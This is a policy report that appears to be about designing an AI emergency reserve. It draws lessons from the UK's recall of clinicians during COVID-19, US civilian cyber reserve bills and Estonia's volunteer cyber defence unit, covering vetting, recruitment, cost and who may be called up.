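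The medical corps could make up for such shortages by enrolling thousands of people during the emergency, because a licence is quick to check and much of the work, such as answering phones or packing supplies, needs little training. A specialist who needs a security clearance cannot join this way because the background investigation would probably take longer than the crisis. An AI reserve would therefore depend almost entirely on the people already on its list, and someone would have to call them every few months to check whether they had changed jobs, let a clearance lapse or lost interest.

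## The recall of retired clinicians during COVID-19

In March 2020 the United Kingdom called back doctors and nurses who had recently stopped practising. They were not a reserve corps, because they had not agreed in advance to serve. But the professional regulators knew who they were and had once assessed them all. By early April tens of thousands had the legal right to practise again. England's national recall scheme eventually put about 4,100 people to work.

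### Emergency registration

A doctor in the UK must be on the register of the General Medical Council (GMC) and hold a licence to practise. Section 18A of the Medical Act 1983 lets the GMC register suitable people temporarily once the health secretary advises it of an emergency. *Witness Statement of Mr Charles Hamilton Massey* (2024), written by the GMC's chief executive for the public inquiry into the pandemic, describes how the GMC used this power. The GMC first wrote to about 15,000 doctors who had left since March 2017 so that they could refuse. The health secretary activated the power on 25 March 2020. The GMC's *COVID-19* notice reports that it had restored 11,856 doctors two days later. By 3 April the total was 34,837, of whom about 12,000 were still on the register and lacked only a licence. Doctors did not have to apply and could opt out at any time. The GMC excluded anyone under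 investigation or with a sanction on their record.

The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) had no such power until the Coronavirus Act came into force on 25 March, less than three weeks after the NMC had sent the health department a list of groups who might be eligible. Nurses had to apply, but the NMC had contacted them a week early, and on 27 March it verified and registered more than 7,000, according to its chief executive (Sutcliffe, 2023, *Witness Statement of Andrea Sutcliffe*). Those who had left within the past three years could practise without restrictions. Nurses who had been away for four or five years had to work under the direction of a permanently registered professional, as did overseas-trained nurses waiting to sit their final UK exam.

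Registering people this fast let in a few who were unsuitable. The NMC later removed 24 of some 22,000 temporary registrants. It had previously rejected applications from ten of the 24 to join or rejoin the permanent register.

### Where people dropped out

Registration allowed returning clinicians to work, but they still needed jobs. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, tried to place them through a programme called Bringing Back Staff. Clinicians submitted an expression of interest and completed a survey about their skills and availability. NHS England removed duplicate and unsuitable applications, and the outsourcing company Capita helped with pre-employment checks. Regional teams then offered names to NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Trusts hire their own staff, so they could turn candidates down.

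NHS England gave its totals in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The figures for nurses and midwives come from a review group that reported to England's chief nursing officer, in NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020). The last column gives figures for New York State's appeal for medical volunteers in spring 2020, from Babb (2020), *‘I want to help, it’s frustrating’*.

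| Stage | England, all professions, to June 2021 | Nurses and midwives, to July 2020 | New York, to 9 April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | No single total | About 73,000 in the UK | Unknown |
| Came forward | 47,000, including duplicates | 14,251 in the UK, of whom 11,834 were in England | Nearly 90,000 |
| Passed first vetting | Over 34,000 | No separate figure | Unknown |
| Completed checks | 14,311 | 3,490 in England | Unknown |
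| Started work | 4,098 | 1,007 in England | Fewer than 9,000 |

The largest loss of nurses came before the process began, when four in five of those eligible did not join the temporary register. Across all professions, about 19,000 of the 33,533 applications that regional teams processed ended before the checks were complete. Only 29% of the clinicians who passed every check started work, and the figure for nurses was the same.

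Official language at the time made the results look better than they were. In the summer of 2020, NHS England's *Focus on recruitment* reported that 8,755 returners had been "deployed to acute services for employment", while only 2,140 had jobs. The nursing review group explained that "deployed" meant an employer had received the person's details.

These counts miss people who went straight to a hospital they knew. Two thirds of temporary registrants replied to an NMC survey in July 2020. Of those, 28% said they had started practising and another 11% had an offer, compared with the 9% of nurses in England who had found work through the national scheme. If none of the registrants who didn't reply were working, the share of all temporary registrants who had started would be about 18%. Some of those were overseas nurses who already had NHS jobs, so the recall probably added fewer.

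Nobody knows how many of the 34,837 doctors worked. The GMC did not hold the data. In September 2021, Whately (2021), in *Doctors*, told Parliament that the health department did not hold it either, partly because some doctors had found work through agencies and private providers. That January, Whately (2021), in *Nurses*, had told MPs that the department did not collect the figure for nurses centrally. The best indication for doctors is a survey of 3,745 restored GPs in October and November 2020, which Pulse obtained under freedom of information law. A quarter had worked or had an offer of work. One doctor told the magazine that the GMC had restored people without consulting them and that quite a number did not feel able to work again.

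### Why so few started work

The checks were too slow for the first wave. On average, 26.5 days passed between Capita receiving a nurse's survey and an NHS employer receiving the nurse's details. At that pace, the details of a nurse who registered on the first day and answered the survey at once would have reached an employer in late April, when the first peak was already passing. In early April, The Independent reported that more than 25,000 people had signed up in ten days, 1,600 had been assigned to trusts and only a few hundred had reached hospitals.

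Some of the delay arose because the survey did not ask enough about nurses' skills or the shifts they could offer, so local teams screened them again. Management in Practice reported that returning staff had to complete 19 forms until NHS England dropped six of them for vaccinators, including proof of training in fire safety and in preventing radicalisation. A former consultant told HSJ, a health service trade journal, that the GMC's part had been very quick, but that they never heard back after filling in NHS England's form on skills and availability.

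It was also unclear who was responsible for contacting returning clinicians. Throughout the pandemic, the GMC received complaints from doctors who wanted to work and had assumed the regulator would place them. By the summer of 2020, regional managers thought local leaders were responsible for keeping in touch with nurses who had passed their checks, but the local leaders the review group interviewed gave no sign of knowing this. About seven in ten of the nurses who had not started work by July told the NMC that no employer had contacted them.

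Many returners were also hard to use. Older people were at greater risk from the virus, so the NMC did not directly invite some of them, though it let them join if they asked. Others changed their minds when they learned what the work involved. Some could work only a few hours, or only away from patients, in jobs that hospitals were already giving to permanent staff who had to shield. Hospitals most needed people with intensive-care skills, but the national plan had aimed to mobilise as many nurses as possible and had not identified which of them had those skills. The regional team for London, where planners expected the first surge, received 7% of the nurses whose details went to employers, though it accounted for 11% of those hired.

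People disagree about how much hospitals wanted the returners. NHS England said the service needed fewer returners than expected because it had managed the first peak. Trusts had cancelled non-urgent operations and moved their own staff to the COVID-19 wards. Eleven directors of nursing told the review group that they had moved up to a quarter of their nurses, who made up more than 75% of the extra nursing staff on those wards. Managers in the group's discussions rejected the idea that demand had simply fallen, and said they would have hired more returners if they had known more about them.

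The managers' account fits the public inquiry's later findings better. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations*, published in March 2026, its chair, Heather Hallett, summed up the health systems' performance as "we coped, but only just". A service that close to collapse could have used more nurses. But in late March and April, hospital managers could move a colleague they knew from a closed clinic within a day, while the names of returning clinicians they did not know arrived weeks later with little detail.

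### Recruits whom employers already knew

Student nurses were deployed much more successfully than retired nurses. About 31,000 students opted in during the first wave, and roughly three in four (23,000) took up paid placements. Their universities already had placement agreements with trusts, ward managers knew roughly what a third-year student could do, and NHS Employers drew up a suitable contract for them. Their education suffered, however, and in the second wave only 5,247 took such placements.

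The nursing review group found a similar pattern at NHS Professionals, an agency that supplies temporary staff to trusts. The agency placed 4,866 recruits whom a trust had already approved, typically because they used to work there, and booked them for 134,458 shifts, or about 28 each. Its other recruits had offered to help without a trust's prior approval. Of these, 3,001 were new to the NHS, and the agency booked them for 18,196 shifts, or about six each. By comparison, NHS England estimates that the 4,098 people who came back through its own programme gave about 250,000 hours of care, or 61 hours each. Even at eight hours a shift, the agency's pre-approved recruits were booked for four times as many hours in total. Some of them were healthcare assistants rather than nurses, and the group warned that not all of the available staff time had turned into shifts worked, but the gap is too wide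 for that to explain all of it.

Even returners who got a placement could find it unpleasant to be new. Ward colleagues often did not know that a nurse had come through the agency's rapid scheme and expected her to take a normal patient load. Some returners had a day's training and others had none. A few left because they felt overwhelmed.

### New York's call for volunteers

New York State asked for medical volunteers in March 2020 and got them even faster than England did. By 1 April at least 82,000 people had offered to help, including recent retirees, people between jobs and professionals who could take a break from their usual work, according to PBS NewsHour's *Call for virus volunteers yields army of health care workers* (2020). Few had reached a hospital, and the Daily Herald's article of the same title reported that hospitals expected to take on about 1,500, less than 2% of the list,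 by the end of that week. In the same week, English trusts had been offered about 6% of England's volunteers.

A week later more than 90% of the volunteers were still unused. One was George Weinhouse, a retired anaesthetist of 67, who had volunteered weeks earlier and checked his messages every day. The state did not publish how many people it had ruled out or how many it had approved but not placed, so it is impossible to say at what stage most of them were lost. The design of the scheme may partly explain this. Hospitals had to request staff through a state form and pay any who wanted wages, according to the University of Rochester Medical Center's *NYSDOH Volunteer Portal*. They more often hired temporary workers through their usual channels, a workforce researcher at the University at Albany told the Long Beach Post. ProPublica's *New York Wants Health Workers to Join the Fight Against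 COVID-19* also described a retired paediatrician who hesitated to volunteer because New York City would not promise to cover her medical bills if she caught the virus.

New York City's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, did better by recruiting clinicians itself. It opened its own portal for emergency and intensive-care doctors, and from 1 April it checked the credentials of 1,000 providers and prepared them for work. Several hundred were soon on site and had worked more than 12,000 hours.

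Massachusetts also asked employers what they needed before it matched anyone. *Matching medical staff to long term care facilities* reports that the state's portal for care homes opened on 8 April 2020 and made its first matches two days later. Homes listed how many of each type of worker they needed and when. Over the next 15 months they requested 34,381 staff, though many homes asked more than once, and only 5,398 people signed up. The homes could not find enough workers while hospitals in neighbouring New York were leaving volunteers idle.

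New York's appeal for technology workers is closer to what an AI reserve would do. The state wanted private-sector experts to work unpaid alongside its own staff for 30 to 90 days. Route Fifty (2020) reported that 7,300 people and 3,500 organisations volunteered between March and May. They produced 19 projects and about 25,000 hours of work, or less than three and a half hours per person who volunteered. No published figures show how many were unsuitable and how many the state could not fit into a project, but with only 19 projects, it probably had no work for most of them.

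### Double counting

The recall gives some of the clearest evidence of how planners come to double-count people whom another employer needs in the same emergency.

Overseas-trained nurses were the clearest case of registration adding few staff. The NMC put 1,718 of them on the temporary register, but many were already working in NHS hospitals as healthcare support workers while they waited for their final exam. Registration was still useful because it let them do more. The review group identified 723 who had not worked for the NHS before, but it could not rule out that they had come from care homes, which were also very short of staff. Of the 4,224 people who offered themselves to NHS Professionals and passed its checks, 1,223 already held an NHS post or were known to a trust.

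People who had left nursing were not necessarily free either. In early March the NMC estimated that around 60,000 people under 65 had let their registration lapse in the previous three years. England's chief nursing officer, Ruth May, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that many were expected to be in other jobs rather than retired. A Dutch study, *The experiences and needs of re-entering nurses during the COVID-19 pandemic*, interviewed 20 nurses who had gone back, most of them within two weeks of applying. None had been retired. Most of those who had kept their registration were working in jobs close to healthcare, such as managing or teaching nursing. Moving nursing teachers onto wards may be the right choice in a crisis, but someone else then has to train new nurses.

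One way to recruit clinicians who now work elsewhere is to ask their employer first. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the UK's benefits system, employs registered nurses in non-clinical jobs. Under an agreement between departments, it invited these nurses to help. Of the 1,009 who were eligible, 829 filled in the survey, a far higher share than among nurses who had left the register. The review group had no figures on how many of them went on to work in a hospital.

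### Later work and the NHS reserves

The returners became more useful once there was work that suited them. From September 2020, NHS England let local health systems say what staff they needed and then looked for people to match. Vaccination clinics could offer flexible hours and a lower risk of infection, and 1,256 of the 4,098 returners who found jobs worked in these clinics. Others took calls for NHS 111, which they could do from home. Returners also helped to clear a backlog of 38,484 assessments for NHS-funded long-term care, which the service had suspended for six months, according to Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *Bringing back staff to continuing healthcare*.

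The temporary register became out of date. In March 2023, it still listed 12,411 nurses and midwives. The NMC asked those who had been off the permanent register for more than three years whether they were practising. Only 816 confirmed that they were, and the NMC removed 10,340 who were not practising or did not reply.

NHS England had meanwhile tried to build a proper reserve. It approved a pilot in October 2020, started it at ten sites in March 2021 and established the Health and Care Reserve that September. The reserve had one part for qualified professionals who would work occasional shifts and another that trained people for narrow support jobs so that nurses could do more skilled work. Clinical Services Journal's *Major drive to recruit NHS reservists* reported that recruits needed no experience, would earn the normal wage for their role and would have a permanent colleague to guide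 them. The reserve recruited 4,000 people for winter pressures and vaccination. NHS England's evidence to the inquiry did not include the number of shifts they worked, which would be a much better measure of what the reserve achieved than the number of recruits.

A later pilot, NHS Emeritus, was for retired consultants. Hospitals would list jobs online and choose among the consultants who put themselves forward, according to National Health Executive's *Retired doctors set return next month, NHS says*. Consultants still had to pass checks and an interview before starting work. During the pandemic, the NHS had also developed a digital passport to spare existing staff repeated checks when they moved between hospitals. It let them carry proof of their checks on a phone, but hospitals could not use it to take on new recruits. In 2026 the public inquiry recommended that governments publish surge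 plans stating the number and type of staff they would need and how they would recruit and train them.

### Former AI company staff as reservists

A government could copy the legal part of the recall quickly. The GMC already had the power it needed, and the NMC was given one within weeks. Placing people took far longer, and an AI reserve would have to do most of that work before an incident. The best model is the nurses whom a trust had already approved. Each reservist could have a named agency that had interviewed them, knew how many hours they could give and had agreed to take them.

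An AI reserve might be less likely to leave its members waiting for work. English hospitals kept returning clinicians waiting partly because they could move their own nurses instead. A federal AI testing team of some 20 people has hardly anyone to move, so it would probably want outside help from the first day, but it would also struggle to supervise many newcomers at once.

Former employees of AI companies look like the closest match for retired clinicians. They have left the employer that would want them back in an emergency, so the risk of double counting is lower. But many have presumably joined another AI company or started their own, just as most lapsed nurses of working age were thought to have other jobs. A recruiter would need to ask about their current employer as well as their former one.

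Former AI company staff's knowledge may go out of date sooner than retired clinicians'. The NMC let nurses return without restrictions for up to three years after leaving, and the GMC went back six years for doctors. Three years would be too long for knowledge of a frontier company's models, although skills such as designing a test or tracing a fault through logs should last longer. A reserve could adapt the NMC's conditions by letting recent leavers lead an investigation and having people who had been away longer work under someone current, with the limit set at perhaps one year instead of three. Former staff may also still own shares in the company whose model they are asked to examine, a conflict of interest that retired nurses seldom face.

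## The civilian cyber reserve proposed to the US Congress

In 2021 US senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a cybersecurity reserve of people who had already worked for the government. Unlike the people the UK recalled to their former profession, these reservists would agree in advance to come back. The senators introduced two more bills in 2023. None of the three became law, but they address many of the practical questions an AI reserve raises, such as who may join, who pays for security clearances and what happens to a reservist's ordinary job.

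### A military reserve and a civilian one

The idea came from two commissions that published their reports in March 2020 and made different recommendations.

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission through the 2019 defence law and asked it for a strategy to defend the country against major cyberattacks. After more than 300 interviews, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) made over 75 recommendations. Recommendation 6.1.7 asked Congress to have the Defense Department assess "the need for, and requirements of, a military cyber reserve", which would "play a central role in mobilizing a surge capacity". The commission suggested several models, including one that would keep people on retainer. It also asked how the department could recruit key people from companies, and civilians with no military background.

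Erica Borghard, who directed one of the commission's task forces, told C4ISRNET (2021) that the commission had in mind a military force "distinct from the Guard, distinct from a civilian cyber corps". The commission wanted the government to get better at recruiting, training and keeping permanent civilian staff. *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) lists the eight workforce recommendations from a later commission white paper. They include apprenticeships, volunteer clinics and more flexible pay, but not a reserve.

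The proposal for a civilian reserve came from the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, which Congress set up under the 2017 defence law. Its report, *Inspired to Serve*, recommended a pilot "Federal Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve" that agencies could call up when they most needed help, according to HSToday and a later Senate report. The commission wanted to build it around "cybersecurity experts who have left Government service for other opportunities", because the government had already paid to develop their skills. Chrissy Houlahan, a Democratic congresswoman who supported the idea, argued that they would also bring clearances and knowledge of government systems, MeriTalk reported.

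Rosen and Blackburn's bills mostly follow the service commission's recommendations. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on one of them, *Department of Homeland Security Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023), credits both that commission and the Solarium Commission, although the latter had asked only for a study of a military force.

### The three bills

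The first bill was the U.S. Senate's *Civilian Cyber Security Reserve Act* (S. 1324, 2021). It would have let the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department each run a pilot. Members would have needed cybersecurity expertise and previous experience working in the federal government or serving in the uniformed services. An agency could have divided its reserve into people who had to respond when called and people who could decline, with different benefits for each group. It could also have reclaimed pay or benefits from anyone who failed to respond.

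The homeland security committee then rewrote the bill to drop the Defense Department, put the pilot in the cyber agency CISA and cap the number of reservists on duty at 30. The rewrite also opened membership to people who had worked as federal contractors or for state, local, tribal or territorial governments, though CISA would have to give priority to former federal staff and service members.

In 2023 the senators split the proposal into two bills. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Homeland Security Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023), or S. 885, largely repeated the rewritten CISA bill. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Defense Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023), or S. 903, proposed requiring the Army to set up a separate reserve for Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyberspace operations.

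| | S. 1324 as introduced, 2021 | S. 885 as the committee approved it, 2023 | S. 903 as introduced, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | Homeland Security and Defense, if they chose to | CISA, if it chose to | The Army, which had to |
| Earlier government service | Federal or uniformed | Federal, uniformed, federal contractor, or state and local | None |
| Most people active at once | No limit | 30 | 50 |
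| Longest appointment | Six months | Six months, then a gap of at least 60 days | 180 days, then a gap of at least 60 days |
| Grounds for activation | National security needs in general | A significant cyber incident | Incidents, regular operations or staff shortages |
| Pay | Not specified | CISA to study it | Not specified |
| Cost of clearances | The original sponsor pays to maintain them | CISA pays | The Army pays |
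| Funding | Such sums as necessary | No new money | No new money |
| Reporting | One report and an outside evaluation within five years | Yearly briefings, a final report and an evaluation within three years | Yearly briefings, a final report and an evaluation within three years |
| Expiry | After six years | After four years | After four years |

Under S. 885, a recruit would sign an agreement setting out each side's obligations. CISA would vet every member and decide whether those who needed a security clearance could have one. These checks apply to members in general, so CISA could finish them before an emergency. The recruit would not count as a federal employee until activation.

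When a significant incident occurred, CISA's director could appoint reservists to temporary federal posts without the usual competition, but would have to notify Congress each time. CISA would check each person for conflicts of interest before appointment, and reservists would have to report any that arose later. The Labor Department would write rules to protect reservists' ordinary jobs at least as strongly as the law that covers military reservists and National Disaster Medical System personnel.

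The bill defined a significant incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. That would cover the suspect AI system on the power grid if officials treated it as a cyber incident. But the definition excluded incidents on national security systems, so CISA probably could not have called in reservists to examine a military warning system raising false alarms.

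S. 885 was weak on training. CISA could appoint reservists only after an incident had occurred, and they were not employees between appointments. The bill required CISA to study training and pay but did not make clear how the agency could pay people to take part in an exercise before an incident. S. 903 was more flexible because the Army could appoint people for ordinary work as well as emergencies. An AI reserve would need a similar power, since specialists who have never worked with an agency can hardly practise with it unpaid in their spare time.

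The later bills were also vague about whether members had to respond when called up. S. 885 would have had CISA study possible penalties for those who did not, and S. 903 did not mention any. Having to repay benefits as a penalty would in any case mean little to an engineer on a frontier AI company's salary.

The reserve would also have been slow to start. CISA would have had 60 days after the bill became law to begin a study and another year to give Congress a plan, and it could not have begun setting up the reserve until it had delivered that plan. It would have had until two years after the bill became law to issue guidance. That pace is reasonable for a four-year experiment, but the AI models a reserve has to deal with can change a great deal in two years.

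### What the CISA reserve would have cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that S. 885 would cost $65 million from 2023 to 2028. About $55 million would go to the reservists and the rest to an office of ten people to recruit and train them and handle their clearances. The CBO expected each full-time post to cost about $440,000 a year, roughly half for salary and benefits and half for network sensors, other equipment and software. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs included the estimate in its report.

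For these figures, the CBO assumed that CISA would keep all 30 posts filled all year, with people rotating through them for up to six months each. CISA would then need at least 60 people a year, and the reserve would work more like a programme of short postings than a surge force. The CBO acknowledged that it could not tell when CISA would activate people, because the bill left that to the agency, and that fewer activations would cost less.

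At the same rate, 30 people serving for three months would cost about $3.3 million. In a year without an incident, the government would pay mainly for the office, at $2 million or $3 million. Computing for model tests could cost an AI reserve far more than network sensors cost a cyber reserve, but keeping a small reserve ready should still be cheap compared with using it.

The CBO's figures also suggest that some reservists would take a large pay cut. Half of the $440,000, or $220,000 a year, is for salary and benefits, which comes to $110,000 for a six-month posting. That may be acceptable to a former official in a security firm. A leading researcher at a frontier AI company would lose far more, unless the employer made up the difference, which would create a conflict of interest.

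Rosen and Blackburn's revised bills provided no new money, so CISA would have had to pay for the reserve from its normal budget. The reserve would have cost at most $19 million a year, less than 1% of the $2.8 billion that Congress gave CISA for 2024. Cost was therefore not a strong reason to reject the pilot, though CISA might have struggled to pay for it if Congress cut its budget.

### What happened in Congress

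The committee approved S. 1324 in July 2021. The U.S. Senate passed the rewritten bill, called the *Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2021), in December 2022. The House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

The proposal for a Pentagon reserve led to repeated studies. The 2021 defence law followed the Solarium Commission's recommendation and ordered the department to evaluate a cyber reserve, which could be uniformed, civilian or mixed. *FY2023 NDAA* (Kamarck and Theohary, 2023), a guide for Congress to the cyber staffing rules in the 2023 defence law, describes what happened to that evaluation, which was due in September 2022. Before it arrived, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a four-year Army pilot for up to 50 people into its version of the 2023 bill. The House version had no such pilot, and the final law replaced it with a study by an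 independent research organisation of whether a civilian reserve was feasible and advisable, taking the overdue evaluation into account. Congress also withheld a quarter of the year's funds for the Pentagon's policy office until it received the evaluation.

Under S. 903, the Army would have had 180 days after Congress received the independent study to submit a plan for its reserve, and could not have started the reserve before submitting the plan. The study's findings do not appear to be public.

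A House subcommittee wanted the Pentagon to explain by the end of May 2024 which institutional obstacles had kept it from acting on three earlier laws about cyber forces in the Guard and reserves, including the 2021 law, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pushing for more integration of National Guard, Reserve personnel*.

In May 2023 the homeland security committee approved the CISA bill, S. 885, by 10 votes to 1. In July, Rosen and Blackburn also submitted the pilot as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, and the Senate ordered it to lie on the table (Congressional Record, 2023). S. 885 reached the Senate's calendar in September. S. 903 never left the Armed Services Committee, though LegiScan's *Department of Defense Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023) lists the Senate's defence bill as a related measure. Both bills lapsed with that Congress on 3 January 2025, the date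 on which BillTrack50 (2023) marks S. 903 as dead.

Congress has since paid more attention to military reservists. In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a plan to integrate them into the active cyber forces, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The 2026 defence law ordered another study, on how to organise and train military reserve units for cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

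The Solarium Commission's successor, CSC 2.0, has also worked with the think tank CSIS on a commission to design a separate military service for cyberspace (CSIS, 2025). That commission reported in June 2026 and proposed a Cyber Force of about 30,000 people, according to MeriTalk. The force would have a Guard but no Reserve, and a far larger share of civilians than most services (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Push for Separate ‘Cyber Force’ Builds, but Questions Remain*).

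The civilian reserve still has supporters. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (January 2026) called on the government to expand both the Guard's cyber mission and civilian cyber reserves. But CISA, which would have run the pilot, was poorly placed to take on a new programme. Ma and Montgomery (2025) complained in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* that the agency lacked stable leadership.

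### Objections and replies

Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, cast the only vote against S. 885, and the committee's report gives no reason for his vote. The Solarium Commission raised more useful objections in its own list of questions for the Pentagon, where it asked whether a reserve would draw people away from companies and from similar work elsewhere in government.

The National Guard is the obvious alternative to a civilian reserve, which looks like duplication if the Guard can already do the job. In 2021 the Guard had roughly 4,000 cyber operators and was the only such force that state governors could call on. The military's standard cyber protection team has 39 people, so the 30 reservists that S. 885 allowed CISA would not have filled one team, and the 50 that S. 903 allowed the Army would have filled only one. Ma and Montgomery's ten priorities for 2025 included the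 Guard's cyber role but not a civilian reserve. GovCIO Media & Research's *Study Highlights Untapped Potential of National Guard in Cyber Missions* describes research that found few legal limits on the Guard's support for the military's defensive cyber work.

The sponsors' bills dealt with part of this problem by barring members of the Selected Reserve, the part of the military reserves that trains regularly, so planners could not count the same person in both forces. But people leaving the armed forces would still have to choose between the two, and they might prefer a civilian reserve with no regular drills.

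In another argument for the reserve, experts told C4ISRNET that the Guard might not have enough people to respond to an attack on several states at once, and that a unit sent elsewhere leaves its own area exposed. Jim Langevin, a congressman who served on the Solarium Commission, argued that officials should decide where and how to use a reserve well before an emergency.

I think the duplication argument is fairly strong for cybersecurity, because 30 or 50 more people would add little to a force of thousands. It is much weaker for AI, because the Guard's cyber teams train mainly to defend networks and few of their members are likely to have looked for a backdoor in a frontier model.

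The objection that employers would lose staff is harder to answer. The CBO judged the cost to employers to be small because no more than 30 people would be away at a time. But its estimate covered the cost of keeping jobs open and maintaining benefits, not the harm to a security firm that loses its best investigator during a national cyberattack, when its customers may be among the victims. The bills did not require the employer's consent, nor did they require CISA to ask whether the employer would need the person in the same emergency. The Guard has this problem too, because many of its cyber specialists work for security companies.

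Two other proposals from 2023 would have made absences easier to plan for. FCW's *Trade group floats cyber national guard plan* (2023) reported that a House bill would have enlisted reservists for three years and assigned them to agencies for 30 days a year. That would suit scheduled projects better than emergencies. The trade group in the article also proposed a corporate reserve, through which companies could help with a government-led response. A company that offers its own people has decided that it can spare them, though it may not offer its best.

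### Why former officials are not enough for AI

Requiring earlier government service had practical advantages. Former officials have already been through a background check, and some still hold a clearance. They know how an agency gives orders, keeps records and handles classified material, so CISA could spend less time training them. The English hospitals that preferred former colleagues to strangers had similar reasons.

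S. 885 required only that a person had once worked for a government or as a federal contractor, without specifying how recently or in what job. A network administrator who had left a county office 15 years earlier could have joined, but an evaluator who had spent the past five years testing frontier models at a non-profit could not have joined without such experience. The British nursing regulator was more careful and took account of how long people had been away.

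The rule would exclude most of the people an AI reserve needs. Former staff of CAISI and the Homeland Security AI Corps would qualify, but they could supply a few dozen reservists at most. The contractor rule would help the reserve recruit from research centres such as RAND and MITRE, and perhaps from the national laboratories. Most researchers at frontier companies and universities have probably never held a qualifying job. Oddly, the Army bill was the only one of the three to require expertise alone, even though it was for a military command with a great deal of classified work.

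Former officials' clearance advantage also shrinks if the government recruits early. S. 885 required CISA to vet members and pay for their clearances. An agency with that power could clear newcomers in the months or years before an emergency, so prior government service would save some time and money at the start but would not be essential. Former officials matter most if a reserve has to be ready within weeks of its creation.

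A better rule for AI would combine parts of the two 2023 bills. It would admit anyone with the right expertise, as S. 903 did, and prefer former officials, as S. 885 did, only for jobs where their experience matters, such as leading a team or dealing with the agencies involved. A former CAISI evaluator could then lead an investigation while people from universities and companies did most of the technical work. Those people would need paid exercises with the agency first, so the law would have to let the government appoint them before an incident.

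## Cyber reserves already operating in Estonia, US states and the European Union

Estonia, several US states and the European Union have set up cyber reserves, although the US Congress never passed legislation to create a civilian one. Estonia relies on volunteers from a national defence organisation, and Ohio puts its volunteers in the state militia. The EU pays security companies in advance and sends their staff. Each has had to decide who may ask for help, whether responders may refuse, and how to protect the secrets responders see on a victim's systems.

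### Estonia's volunteer cyber unit

In spring 2007, cyberattacks hit Estonian websites during street protests over the removal of a Soviet war memorial. Security specialists in the country's banks, telecoms companies and government already knew one another, partly from building internet banking and a national electronic identity system, and many people credited their cooperation with limiting the damage. *The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League* (Kaska, Osula and Stinissen, 2013) describes how this informal network became a reserve. In September 2007 Ülo Jaaksoo, who ran the software company Cybernetica, proposed a "Cyber Defence League" modelled on the Estonian Defence League, an armed volunteer organisation founded in 1918. Volunteers formed the first groups in Tallinn and Tartu in 2009, and the government made the unit an official part of the Defence League in January 2011.

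The cyber unit could therefore use the League's existing rules on discipline, injuries and leave from work, though some of them suited computer specialists badly. The law listed the equipment that the armed forces had to supply, including uniforms and ammunition, but did not mention computers. Under Riigikogu's *The Estonian Defence League Act* (2013), a member on duty must wear a uniform or at least the League's insignia on ordinary clothes. Members called to a cyber incident must also have passed a medical examination. Kaska and colleagues thought the health rules might needlessly keep good specialists out. Estonia's parliament has since made those rules easier to meet, and a valid driving licence now counts as proof.

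Only Estonian citizens aged 18 or over can become active members. An applicant to the cyber unit normally needs recommendations from two existing members, who are morally responsible for the choice, and agrees to a background check. Under the rules in force in 2013, the unit's commander had three months to decide. Someone who knew no members could take part as a candidate for up to a year while members got to know them. The unit also takes lawyers, policy specialists and teachers with relevant knowledge. Foreigners can join the League as supporting members, but the law bars supporting members from its cyber security work.

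The League had more than 22,500 members in 2013, including its women's and youth organisations, but it did not publish the size of the cyber unit. Kaska and colleagues write that the unit aimed for a core group of highly trained professionals. Jaan Priisalu, who helped found the unit, described it more modestly in The Irish Times' *Ireland must learn lessons from Estonia on cybersecurity* as "a mix of rookies and teachers."

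Training takes up most of the unit's time. Members teach one another, give talks in schools and join exercises such as Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs every year. In 2011 and 2012 they held eight seminars for government bodies. *Small State, Digital Giant* (Huismans, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by Microsoft, reports that Estonians join the Defence League mainly because they see Russia as a threat, and that volunteering surged after the invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. The cyber unit also advertises practical skills that members can use in their private-sector careers. An AI reserve could offer the same benefit, but only if its exercises were hard enough to teach evaluators from frontier AI companies something new.

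The unit's recorded work in its early years was mostly preventive. It supplied software that screened public schools' computers for malware, and it helped install and test the national electronic voting system.

### Who may call the volunteers, and who may refuse

The Defence League can help with cyber security only under the direction of a competent authority, usually the Information System Authority (RIA), the state agency that coordinates the response to cyber incidents. The detailed procedure, still a draft when Kaska and colleagues wrote, required the authority to send the League's commander a request stating the purpose, tasks and likely duration. The commander would then weigh the danger to people, property and critical infrastructure against the cost, and check whether members with the right skills were free. A private company had to apply through RIA or another authorised body, which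 would first consider whether its own staff could handle the problem.

The draft allowed volunteers to be called out only as a last resort, when the responsible authority could not do the job in time and had no other means of getting it done. The study points out that an authority in that position is probably missing a rare skill rather than extra people, so nobody could replace the volunteers, even though the law treats them as a supplement.

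Yet members may refuse to begin a duty if they have a good reason, and the League cannot punish them for it. In a large attack, many would have one because their employers would need them. Kaska and colleagues considered having the government sign agreements with the employers of key members. They doubted this would work, because any sensible employer would insist on a clause releasing it from the agreement in an unforeseeable crisis, which is when the government would want the member. They suggested stronger legal guarantees for volunteers and their employers, and advised planners to assume that some members would not come.

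In 2013 members could take up to ten days of unpaid leave a year for League activities. Estonia's parliament has since raised this to 30 days for military training and for tasks such as cyber security, if the unit's leader asks for it in writing. The League may compensate members for the lost pay, but it calculates the amount from the national average wage, which would cover only a small part of a senior AI researcher's salary.

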